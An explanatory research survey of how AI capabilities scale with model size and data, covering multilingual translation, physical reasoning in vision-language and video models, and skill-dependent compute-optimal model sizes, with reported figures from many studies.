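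Performance on source-original and target-original tests improved at about the same rate with more data, but at different rates with more parameters. The origin of the test text therefore matters much more when deciding how large a model to build than when deciding how many sentence pairs to collect.

These results are not good evidence that translation improves faster with data than general language modelling does. Bansal and colleagues point out that their exponents are about three times the 0.1 that earlier studies found for general language modelling, but that comparison depends on the formula used. The Hoffmann law, which has a separate floor, gives general text a data exponent of 0.28 as published and 0.37 as corrected.

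### Two language pairs in one model

Most translation systems handle many languages, and the pairs then share one set of parameters. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained over 200 models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time. They varied the share of training examples that came from each pair, from 5% to 95%, and compared the results with models trained on a single pair. For each pair, the loss followed

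loss = E + β·N^(−α)

Raising the pair's share of the training examples from a tenth to nine tenths changed only the multiplier β. The exponent and the floor stayed the same within the uncertainty of the fit.

This allowed the researchers to calculate a pair's effective parameters, meaning the number of parameters a single-pair model would need to translate that pair equally well. Because the exponents are equal, a pair's effective parameters are the same fraction of N at every scale. In models that translated out of English, that fraction was close to the pair's share of the training examples. A 1-billion-parameter model trained equally on English–German and English–Chinese was about as good at each as a single-pair model with 500 million parameters.

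Language pairs with a small share of the examples did better than this rule suggests. A pair with 5% of the examples effectively had more than 15% of the model's capacity when translating out of English, and more than 30% when translating into English. In general, pairs helped each other much more in models that translated into English. Every pair included English, so it is unclear whether this is because English is special as a target or because capacity is easier to share between several source languages than between several target languages.

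Similarity between the languages made no visible difference. Sharing a model with French helped German translation no more than sharing one with Chinese. This evidence covers only three foreign languages, all with hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, and one would expect a related language to help most when a language has little text of its own.

### Translation in general language models

General language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM learned to translate without being trained specifically for it. They could do this with a few examples in the prompt, or none, and were better at translating into English than out of it.

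This is partly because their training text contained translations by accident. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data for text that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence pair. There were more than 30 million pairs in total, with over a million for each of the best-represented languages and thousands for each of the others. The number of passages containing translations in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of passages in that language alone, so a language with little text on the web also had few accidental translations.

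The researchers then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the pairs they had found. For translation from well-resourced languages into English, removing the pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score by 7.4 BLEU points with no examples and 5.9 points with five examples. At 8 billion parameters, the drop was 2 to 3 points in several conditions. Small models seem to depend on explicit translations, while larger ones learn more of the ability from other text. Without the pairs, scores would therefore start lower but rise faster with model size over this range.

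PaLM's weakness in translating out of English was partly due to prompting. With no examples and a standard prompt that named the languages in English, the full 540-billion-parameter model answered in the right language only 69% of the time. Writing each language's name in that language raised this to 97%, and the average score on chrF, which measures overlap in characters, rose from 31 to 45. With five examples, the score reached 50. When translating into English, PaLM answered in English about 99% of the time with either prompt.

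The test set also complicates the comparison between directions. The researchers used FLORES, which consists of English Wikipedia sentences and their translations, so tests of translation into English are always target-original and tests of translation out of English are always source-original. In the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, increasing model size kept improving results on target-original tests but soon stopped improving them on source-original tests. One direction can therefore appear to benefit more from scale because of the language in which the test sentences were originally written.

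Developers can also combine the two approaches, by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it on sentence pairs. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter model and translation from English into German, French and Romanian. When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, translation scores followed

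score = (log(A·D^a))^b

where D is the amount of pretraining text. If b is 1, each tenfold increase in D adds the same number of points.

With less suitable pretraining text, the law sometimes broke down. For English to French, pretraining on English alone raised BLEU at first, but with more text the score fluctuated or fell, even as the loss on the translations kept improving. Pretraining on German or Romanian alone had the same effect, while French alone worked almost as well as the balanced mix. BLEU fell because the output matched fewer word sequences in the reference translations, not because of the penalty for short output. English to German showed no such breakdown, even after pretraining on only French or only Romanian, so language overlap does not fully predict when the law will fail.

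Pretraining helped most when translation data were scarce. With 21 billion tokens of English–French sentence pairs for fine-tuning, it made little or no difference.

### Scaling laws for many languages

The newest multilingual scaling laws measure how well models predict text in each language, which is only an indirect measure of how well they translate. The largest such study, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula to each of six languages, with one exponent for both size and data. The table gives each language's exponent for three kinds of model: those trained on one language with a token vocabulary made for it, those trained on one language with a vocabulary made for many, and those trained on many languages at once.

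| Language | Unique tokens available | One language, own vocabulary | One language, shared vocabulary | Many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

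Longpre and colleagues judge the languages' curves to be nearly parallel, and the data support that better than they support a natural rate for each language. Changing only the vocabulary moved English's exponent from well below French's to well above it. Swahili has the lowest exponent in both single-language columns, but its fitted floor was zero in each, and a lower floor goes with a lower exponent. In the last column, nearly all the floors are zero and the exponents are almost equal.

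The amount of available text makes a clearer difference. The curves for Hindi and Swahili flattened as the training text began to repeat. One remedy is to continue training a multilingual model on the target language. This beat training from scratch for the first 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching that point in Hindi would require at least 18 passes through all the available text.

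Adding languages to a model has a cost, known as the curse of multilinguality, because they compete for its capacity. Longpre and colleagues describe it with

loss = E + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

where K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens per language. The positive power means that more languages need a larger model. The small negative power means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help. To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

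How much one language helps another depends on the pair. In paired training, languages with the same writing system had an average transfer score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for languages with different ones. A score of zero means no net help or harm. This differs from Fernandes and colleagues' finding for translation, perhaps because they tested so few languages and had so much data for each. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also treats transfer as the key quantity. For models of up to 1.46 billion parameters, it predicts a language's loss under different data mixes from the total help it receives from the other languages.

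In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a way to let a model store more without much more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, but uses only a few of them (here one per layer) for each token. The researchers expanded training from 12 languages to 200 while holding the tokens for each original language constant. This raised the average loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models but by only 0.014 with 32 experts, a reduction of 83% in the increase. Two repetitions at one model size gave reductions of 83% and 66%. On text from outside the training collection, the reduction was smaller, between 20% and 62%.

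The average loss hid declines in particular languages. When one model was expanded from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the compute. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. Getting all 50 back to their earlier level took 2.32 times the compute.

Languages with little text also lag behind in translation. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM averaged 40.6 BLEU when translating into English from four high-resource languages and 35.4 from 29 low-resource ones. These scores are comparable because the English reference sentences are the same for every language. The gap was still a research problem in 2026, as the title of *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) indicates.

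A single rate of improvement for translation would average over these differences. The gain from a larger model depends on the direction of translation and on whether the test sentences are original or translated, and the gain from more data depends on whether people or machines wrote it. The language matters mainly because some languages have more text than others. An accurate forecast for English–German could therefore be of little use for predicting how translation into Swahili will improve.

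## How physical reasoning improves with model size and data

Researchers use "physical reasoning" to mean several abilities, which respond differently to scale. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) separates common sense about everyday tasks, the ability to detect impossible events, and knowledge of theoretical physics. A model could solve a written problem about a falling ball but fail to recognize that a video of a ball passing through a wall shows something impossible.

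### Written questions about everyday objects

Each question in PIQA gives a practical goal, such as cooling soup quickly, and two methods, and the model has to pick the one that works. Guessing gets 50%, and people get about 95%. In 2020, OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on it. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from about 65% at 125 million parameters to 81% at 175 billion. OpenAI had trained every size on the same number of tokens, so the gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in parameters came from size.

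That is slow, but even the smallest model scored above chance, so there was no threshold to cross. Bhagia and colleagues also found PIQA to be one of the more predictable tests. The test has no images, so these results show only what models learn about objects from written descriptions.

### Physics problems

*PhysicsArena* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,103 high-school physics problems with diagrams, mostly about magnetism, electricity and Newton's laws. Each model writes out a full solution, and GPT-4o marks it correct only if the whole chain of reasoning agrees with a reference solution. The Qwen2.5-VL models solved 8.4% of the problems at 3 billion parameters, 14.4% at 7 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion. The 72-billion-parameter version did no better, at 30.5%.

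Scores rise by 22 points between 3 and 32 billion parameters, about a tenfold increase in size, compared with 5 points for GPT-3 on PIQA. The two rates are hard to compare because the first test requires a complete solution, while PIQA requires a choice between two options.

The scores are out of date. The best model Dai and colleagues tested solved 33.5% of the problems, and they concluded that a large gap remained. But the leading models that Romero and colleagues cite had passed the average expert on GPQA Diamond, which includes physics questions. Reading diagrams may still be a separate difficulty, since Dai and colleagues identified poor visual understanding as the main bottleneck in the models they tested.

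### Conservation tasks

Some of the best-known evidence that size does not help comes from a test based on Jean Piaget's experiments with children. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 112 vision-language models (which take images and text as input) a series of video frames and asked whether a quantity had stayed the same. In a conservation task, the quantity stays the same, as when someone pours all the liquid from a tall glass into a short one or spreads out a row of coins. In the matched control, the quantity changes because some liquid stays behind or the row gains a coin. Guessing among the three possible answers gets 33%, and six human participants averaged 98%.

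Among models with 1 to 76 billion parameters, size barely predicted accuracy on the conservation tasks, explaining 1.9% of the variance. It explained 23.9% of the variance in accuracy on the controls.

Part of the reason is a bias towards one answer. A model that always answers "same" gets every conservation task right and every control wrong. A 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 comes close, scoring 96% on the conservation tasks and 2% on the controls. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 65% and 52%. The smaller model looks much better on the conservation tasks alone, although it barely distinguishes the two kinds of video. Across all 112 models, the two scores were negatively correlated (−0.51).

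Giving credit only when a model gets both videos of a pair right removes this advantage. On that measure, Qwen3-VL improves from 5.6% at 2 billion parameters to 6.8% at 4 billion, 8.6% at 8 billion and 31.2% at 32 billion. Two independent guesses among three options are both right 11% of the time, and 27 of the models scored higher than that. Luo and colleagues instead put chance at 33.3% for pairs as well, a level only three models exceeded.

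Two of the model families also took the high-school physics test, so the same models can be compared on both.

| Model | Parameters | Physics problems solved | Conservation pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 30.5% | 17.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 2 billion | 3.0% | 10.9% |
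| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 38 billion | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 billion | 21.2% | 19.3% |

In both families, the largest models do far better than the smallest on both tests, but the improvement stops at around 32 to 38 billion parameters. These data therefore don't support the claim that solving physics problems improves with model size while judging physical changes does not.

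It also matters which part of the model grew, which a graph of accuracy against total parameters doesn't show. All four Qwen2.5-VL models have a vision encoder (the part that turns images into input for the language model) of about 600 million parameters, so nearly all the extra parameters in the larger models are in the language model. In InternVL2.5, the two larger models have a vision encoder 20 times as large as that of the smaller ones, and are also built on a different language model.

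### Impossible events in video

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from infant psychology, in which researchers measure how long babies look at events that should surprise them. Each scene has four computer-generated videos, two possible and two impossible. In two videos of one scene, a ball rolls towards a brick and either hits it or passes straight through. In the other two there is no brick, so the ball should carry straight on. The same path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, which makes it hard to score well by judging the motion alone.

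Vision-language models answer in words. For models that only predict video, the researchers compare prediction errors, which should be larger when something impossible happens. The eight models they tested scored between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for chance and 96% for people. These scores slightly overstate the models' performance because most models had about a dozen runs and only the best run counted.

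A version of V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored 98% on the original IntPhys test, which had simpler scenes, but only 54% on IntPhys 2. The newer test has realistic scenes and moving cameras, and objects stay out of view for longer. Video training alone was enough for the model to detect impossible events in simple scenes, so general claims that models cannot learn this from video are out of date. What the model learned did not carry over to harder scenes, perhaps because they require more memory.

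### Generating physically consistent video

Video generators face a harder task, because they have to produce the motion themselves. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested this with pairs of objects. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, for instance, whatever the scale of the scene or the frame rate of the video. Each model receives a text prompt and the first frame of a real recording, and software tracks the objects in the video that it generates. For most of the phenomena, the score is

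S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times. If one block takes 1 second and the other 1.5, S is 0.8. For projectiles and momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the right object travels farther.

| Phenomenon | Cosmos 2.5, 2 → 14 billion | Wan 2.2, 5 → 14 billion | Veo 3.1 | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.08 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
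| Rotational inertia | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Pendulum | 0.21 → 0.38 | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gravity | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Restitution (bouncing) | 0.27 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Projectile | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Spring | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Momentum | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
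| Overall | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, overall scores rose with model size in both the Cosmos and Wan families, and Wan's doubled, yet they conclude that a larger network does not improve physical consistency. The gains were uneven. Scores for friction and pendulums improved in both families, while restitution got worse in Cosmos and much better in Wan. Momentum got slightly worse in both, but its scores were already so low that they could not have fallen much.

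Every model also scores below 0.08 on momentum, although a generator that chose at random which of the two blocks travels farther would get the order right about half the time. Such consistent failure suggests that something more basic goes wrong in the collisions, such as the blocks barely moving. If so, the score is weak evidence of whether a model has learned how momentum works.

### More video and different video

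There is less evidence on how data affects physical reasoning. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the kind of video matters more than the amount. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and compared it on IntPhys 2 with models that other researchers had trained.

| Training video | Hours | Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
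|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tutorials | 128 | V-JEPA | 326 million | 54% |
| Children's head cameras | 472 | V-JEPA | 215 million | 50% |
| Children's head cameras | 472 | VideoMAE | not given | 53% |
| Large mixed collection | 1.73 million | V-JEPA 2 | 654 million | 52% |

The largest collection had about 13,500 times as much video as the smallest, but the model trained on it scored 2 points lower. Every model scored near chance, so the test can't separate good training data from bad or show that data volume doesn't matter. The way the test is run also affects the score more than the data did. Bordes and colleagues got 57.5% for what appears to be the same V-JEPA 2 model that scored 52% here.

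Simulated data allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers control exactly what the training videos contain. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes move and collide according to the laws of mechanics. They trained video generators of different sizes on different amounts of this video and tested them on three kinds of case:

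- In familiar cases, with the same kinds of objects and speeds as in training, predictions became almost perfect with scale.
- In new combinations of familiar elements, predictions improved measurably with scale.
- In cases outside the training range, such as unfamiliar speeds, the models failed, and scale did not fix this.

The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future? (2024)* groups the new combinations with the failures, which hides the most useful result for forecasting. Most real-world situations are new combinations of familiar things, so a model that improves on them could become quite reliable without learning a general law.

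Failures outside the training range suggest that the models imitate the closest training example, which Kang and colleagues call "case-based" behaviour. Such a model would tend to show an unusually fast ball moving at a more familiar speed.

### Whether low scores mean that the ability does not scale

Researchers have drawn conclusions of different strengths from results like these. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng et al., 2025) found that scaling up models is not enough on its own to make generated video obey physical common sense. This finding is compatible with steady gains from scale. Supporting the stronger claim, that scale has no effect, requires models that score high enough for a change to show, and in most of these tests no model does.

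A model can improve a lot while its score stays near zero, as an experiment with a simulated Rubik's Cube shows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, trained models to continue a video of a 2×2×2 cube through nine prescribed turns. Only three faces are visible, so the model has to keep track of stickers that go out of view and come back. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers have the right colour.

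When trained with about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters got 0.3% of frames right, while one with 70 million got 44.6%. With about 30 times as much compute, the larger model got 83.7% right. Experiments that stopped at the lower budget would have suggested that larger models are worse at the task.

Comparing the models' losses instead would not have solved the problem. After each had trained on 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. The loss measures errors across the whole encoded video, so a model can reduce it a great deal by drawing the cube well, even with the wrong colours on it. Within a single model, accuracy generally rose as the loss fell.

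The same experiment gives some support to the pessimists. For a model with 120 million parameters, increasing the training set from 5 million to 8 million videos raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.3%. Larger models were more accurate, but the resources needed for further improvement grew quickly as errors became rare.

Comparisons across model families have the same weakness as observational scaling laws, because they mix the effect of size with the effects of data and methods. In the conservation study, a recent small model can beat an old large one. Such comparisons can show that size predicts the score poorly, but isolating the effect of extra parameters requires training several sizes of the same model on the same data, as Kang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did.

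The third objection is that most of the tested models are open ones, which are usually behind the frontier. This matters for the conservation pairs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 37%, while most of the 112 models scored below 10%. The claim that models perform near chance was already false for the leading models in that study, although they scored far below people, who got 97%.

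The objection is weaker for video generation. Google's Veo 3.1 and Omni scored 0.38 and 0.41 on Principia, slightly below the open Wan model with 14 billion parameters. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also asked vision-language models to judge whether real and simulated videos obeyed the laws of physics. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. Extra size did not help Qwen's models on this task, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model 50%.

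Video generators still had trouble with unexpected events in November 2026. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) cut off 1,487 clips of accidents and cooking mistakes at the moment when the mishap had become unavoidable. When the generators were asked to continue the clips, they tended to turn the scene back into a routine action, so a child who had begun to stumble might keep running.

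In these 2026 results, the weaker claim still holds for video generation, since neither scale nor commercial resources had produced reliable physics. It is less certain for vision-language models, because the newest one compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is no longer at the frontier and general models have improved very quickly since.

### Why visual physical reasoning has improved slowly

One explanation is that people seldom write down physical facts that everyone can see, so text contains too little about them. This fits the slow gains on PIQA, but on the visual tasks the problem seems to be that models rely too much on what they learned from text. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank images, models gave the correct answer, "same", on 86% of the conservation tasks, compared with about 60% with the real frames. The models had apparently learned the textbook answer from text, and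 the images mostly disrupted it. Sreekumar and Boddeti also found that models relied mainly on language and could ignore videos that demonstrated how objects behave.

The errors persisted when Luo and colleagues gave 12 models a detailed written account of each video in place of the frames. The models still mostly answered "same" for number and length, whether or not this was right. For volume and size, they switched to answering that the quantity had changed, which was wrong in nearly all the conservation tasks. A shortage of text about the scene therefore can't explain these errors.

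A second explanation is that ordinary video seldom isolates causes, because many things change at once. Routine outcomes also greatly outnumber accidents, so a model can reduce its loss by predicting whatever usually happens. The experiment by Peddi and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a language model examine only the footage before the accident and describe what was about to go wrong. When the prompt included that description, the generators produced videos closer to the real accident. The generators could therefore depict the accident, and the footage contained enough clues to anticipate it, but by default they generated the routine event.

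However, cleaner video alone is not enough. The simulated videos in Kang and colleagues' experiment showed a few plain shapes moving according to known physical laws, with no distracting detail, and the models still failed outside the range of their training data.

The training objective has the strongest experimental support. When Guo and colleagues gave a model the sticker colours as symbols instead of video, a network with only 2.8 million parameters learned to track the cube. It got 94% or 99.9% of the final states right after 20 turns, depending on its design. The rules of the cube are therefore easy to learn, but learning them through video prediction is difficult. Adding information about the cube's state to the training of a 20-million-parameter video model raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same number of training videos.

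Results on the original IntPhys test support the same conclusion. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored 59%, while V-JEPA, which predicts a learned summary of the missing video, scored 98%. But the models also differ in other ways, and V-JEPA's advantage disappeared on IntPhys 2. The state of a Rubik's Cube is also much easier to label than the state of a kitchen, so the gain from extra supervision may be hard to reproduce in ordinary scenes.

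The last candidate is the lack of interaction. Children push and drop things and see what happens, while a video model only receives recordings. Su and colleagues suggest that records of movement and action may need to be added to video, and *World Models (2026)*, a survey, leaves open whether passive video can be enough. The head-camera experiment does not settle this, because its 472 hours of video are far less than a child's visual experience and include no record of what the children did. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same hours of video with and without the matching actions, which robot manipulation data could supply.

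## Why some skills need larger models and others need more data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more tokens. The best split between the two may differ from one skill to another. Comparing the best splits for two skills shows which depends more on model size and which more on data.

### The fixed-budget experiment

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so under a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, a developer can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Researchers find the best split for a skill in four steps:

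1. They train models of several sizes, each on the number of tokens that uses up the budget.
2. They measure each model's loss on a test of the skill.
3. They plot loss against model size and fit a parabola. The curve is U-shaped because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have had too little training. Its lowest point is the skill's compute optimum.
4. They repeat this with other budgets to see how the optimum moves.

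At a given compute budget, a skill is capacity-hungry if its optimal model has more parameters, and so fewer training tokens, than the optimal model for general text. It is data-hungry if its optimal model has fewer parameters and more training tokens.

In terms of the Hoffmann formula, the optimum is the point where

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the optimal split of compute between parameters and tokens, a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount. A skill with a larger coefficient A has a larger penalty for small model size, so its optimum has more parameters. With the corrected exponents, doubling A makes the best model about 2.6 times as large. A skill can therefore be capacity-hungry without having a larger size exponent, and being capacity-hungry does not mean that it improves faster.

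### Factual questions and code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, ran this experiment at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 test sets, nine of factual questions and ten of code. They looked for patterns in nine sets that included both kinds, then checked them on the other ten, which also included both. This check is weaker for factual questions, because the held-out questions come from the same four collections as the first ones.

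Factual questions needed larger models than was optimal for general text, especially at the smaller compute budgets, and code needed more data. The pattern appeared in the hypothesis set and again in the held-out set. The optimum for general text came from the published scaling law for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta.

The training text was 58% factual and 20% code, so code skills might have needed more data only because the text contained too little code. To test this, the researchers used the smallest budget and varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. Raising the share of relevant text moved a skill's optimum towards more parameters, presumably because a lack of data then limited the skill less. But at equal shares of relevant text, the optimal model was still larger for factual questions than for code, and its size rose faster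 as the share grew. The two optima were equal when the training data had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

The gap was wider when Roberts and colleagues counted only tests in Python, a very common programming language. For tests that included rarer languages, the optimal model had more parameters. The researchers did not design the experiment to test the effect of rarity, but the result suggests that rarity matters as well as the kind of skill.

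The best model size for general text also depends on the validation set, the held-back text on which developers measure loss. Roberts and colleagues compared three validation sets, two of web pages and one of code. With the original training data mix, the best model size differed between validation sets by over 30% at the smallest compute budget and by over 10% at each of the three largest. With some other mixes, the difference at the smallest budget was nearly 50%. Loss on the web pages tracked loss on factual questions, so a developer who measures loss only on web text will tend to choose a larger model than is best for code.

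Such an error may raise loss only slightly. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, a model 50% larger than the optimum has about 1% more reducible loss for the same compute, though a tenfold error in size would raise it by about 36%. The experiment is therefore more useful for understanding how skills differ than for saving compute.

Other studies mostly agree that the best ratio of data to parameters depends on the skill. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that code needs substantially more data per parameter than ordinary language, and attributes this to the repetitiveness of code. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, kept rising with more parameters, while reasoning scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025)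 compares models from many families and estimates that the best split has more tokens for MATH, a set of competition problems, and more parameters for HellaSwag and BBH. BBH mostly tests multi-step reasoning, so the division is not simply between knowledge and reasoning.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by contrast, found that the best ratio stayed at around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter regardless of the method used to select training text. All the methods selected from collections of web text, so they may have changed the data less than Roberts and colleagues did by adding or removing code.

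### How many facts a model can store

The usual explanation for the difference is that rules compress better than facts. The rule for closing brackets covers any number of cases, but a model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so it has to store each one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much space facts take up in a model. They generated biographies for up to 20 million invented people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender. Together these contain about 47.6 bits of information per person. The biographies also named each person's work city, but the employer determined it, so a model didn't have to store it separately for each person.

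They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies and used the losses to calculate how many bits each model had stored. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, in varying words, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the details of 10 million people, not counting their names, takes about 240 million parameters. The limit hardly depended on the model's depth, width or design.

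When the text stated each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Repeating each fact ten times as often therefore doubles the number of facts stored, but doubling the parameters does the same with a fifth of the compute. Factual questions would therefore need larger models whenever there are more facts than the model can hold, at least for facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times.

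Capacity also depends on what else is in the training data. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker before the useful passages reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to good conditions, and models trained on ordinary web text may store much less.

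### Factual recall in published models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested recall of real facts with 1,311 questions that ranged from well known to obscure. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores, but this is partly built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

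The trend over time is better evidence. If facts cannot be compressed, newer models should recall no more than older ones of the same size, even if they reason better. Li estimated how much scores rose per month with size held constant:

| Test | What it mainly tests | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | Recall of facts | 0.09 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 |
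| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and harder reasoning | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 |

Developers had made models of a given size much better at science questions but hardly any better at recalling facts, as the explanation predicts. Li did not select the questions in SimpleQA, which shows the same flat trend, though from only 10 models.

Recall also depends on how often the training text states a particular fact. For the best-known institutions and places in the test, models recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. The names of famous institutions and places appear often in the training text, but few of those mentions include the founding year.

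The flat MMLU scores in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* are weak evidence about how well models store facts, although they seem to contradict these results, especially since the same models' arithmetic improved from 2.4% to 31% with size. The MMLU questions in that test of "knowledge" were mathematics problems, and the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Facts compared with language ability

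If size matters mainly for storing facts, language ability should improve more slowly than factual recall as models grow. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared the two in 23 models of 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The language tests covered grammar, word meanings and whether one sentence follows from another. For each tenfold increase in parameters, scores rose by about 14 points for facts recalled from memory and about 7 points for language. Size explained 81% of the variation in factual scores and about half of the variation in language scores.

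The twofold difference is less impressive than it looks. Guessing gets about half of most of the language questions right but almost none of the open trivia questions, so language scores have much less room to rise. The pattern also varies between model families:

| Models | Parameters | Language score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 → 32 billion | 65% → 71% | 32% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 → 3 billion | 62% → 69% | 20% → 40% |
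| Qwen2.5 | 3 → 33 billion | 69% → 77% | 40% → 43% |

In the OLMo models, factual scores rose more than four times as much as language scores. But between the 3-billion-parameter and 33-billion-parameter Qwen models, language scores rose more than factual scores. The factual score is also not a pure measure of stored facts, because part of it comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. The comparison therefore supports the explanation less strongly than the measurements of storage do.

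### Rare tasks in small and large models

In the Hoffmann formula, part of the loss depends only on model size, so more data cannot remove it. With the corrected constants, a 1-billion-parameter model would have a reducible loss of 0.36 even with unlimited data, while a 10-billion-parameter model would reach 0.31 with only 200 billion tokens. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigates what larger models learn that smaller ones cannot.

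In a simplified case, a model has room for a limited number of features and trains on a mixture of tasks. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task it explains, and the model does best by keeping the most valuable features. Suppose task A is 100 times as common as task B, and the features of each task explain amounts proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The ninth feature of A is then worth 100/81, or about 1.2, while the first feature of B is worth 1. A model with room for nine features would use all of them for A and learn nothing about B.

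Small models learn a little whenever a rare task appears, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next example. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks well. Those tasks then cause only weak updates, so what the model learned about the rare task lasts until the task appears again. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples at once. The total number of examples was unchanged, but the small models forgot the task during the gaps, while larger ones retained more of it and built on it.

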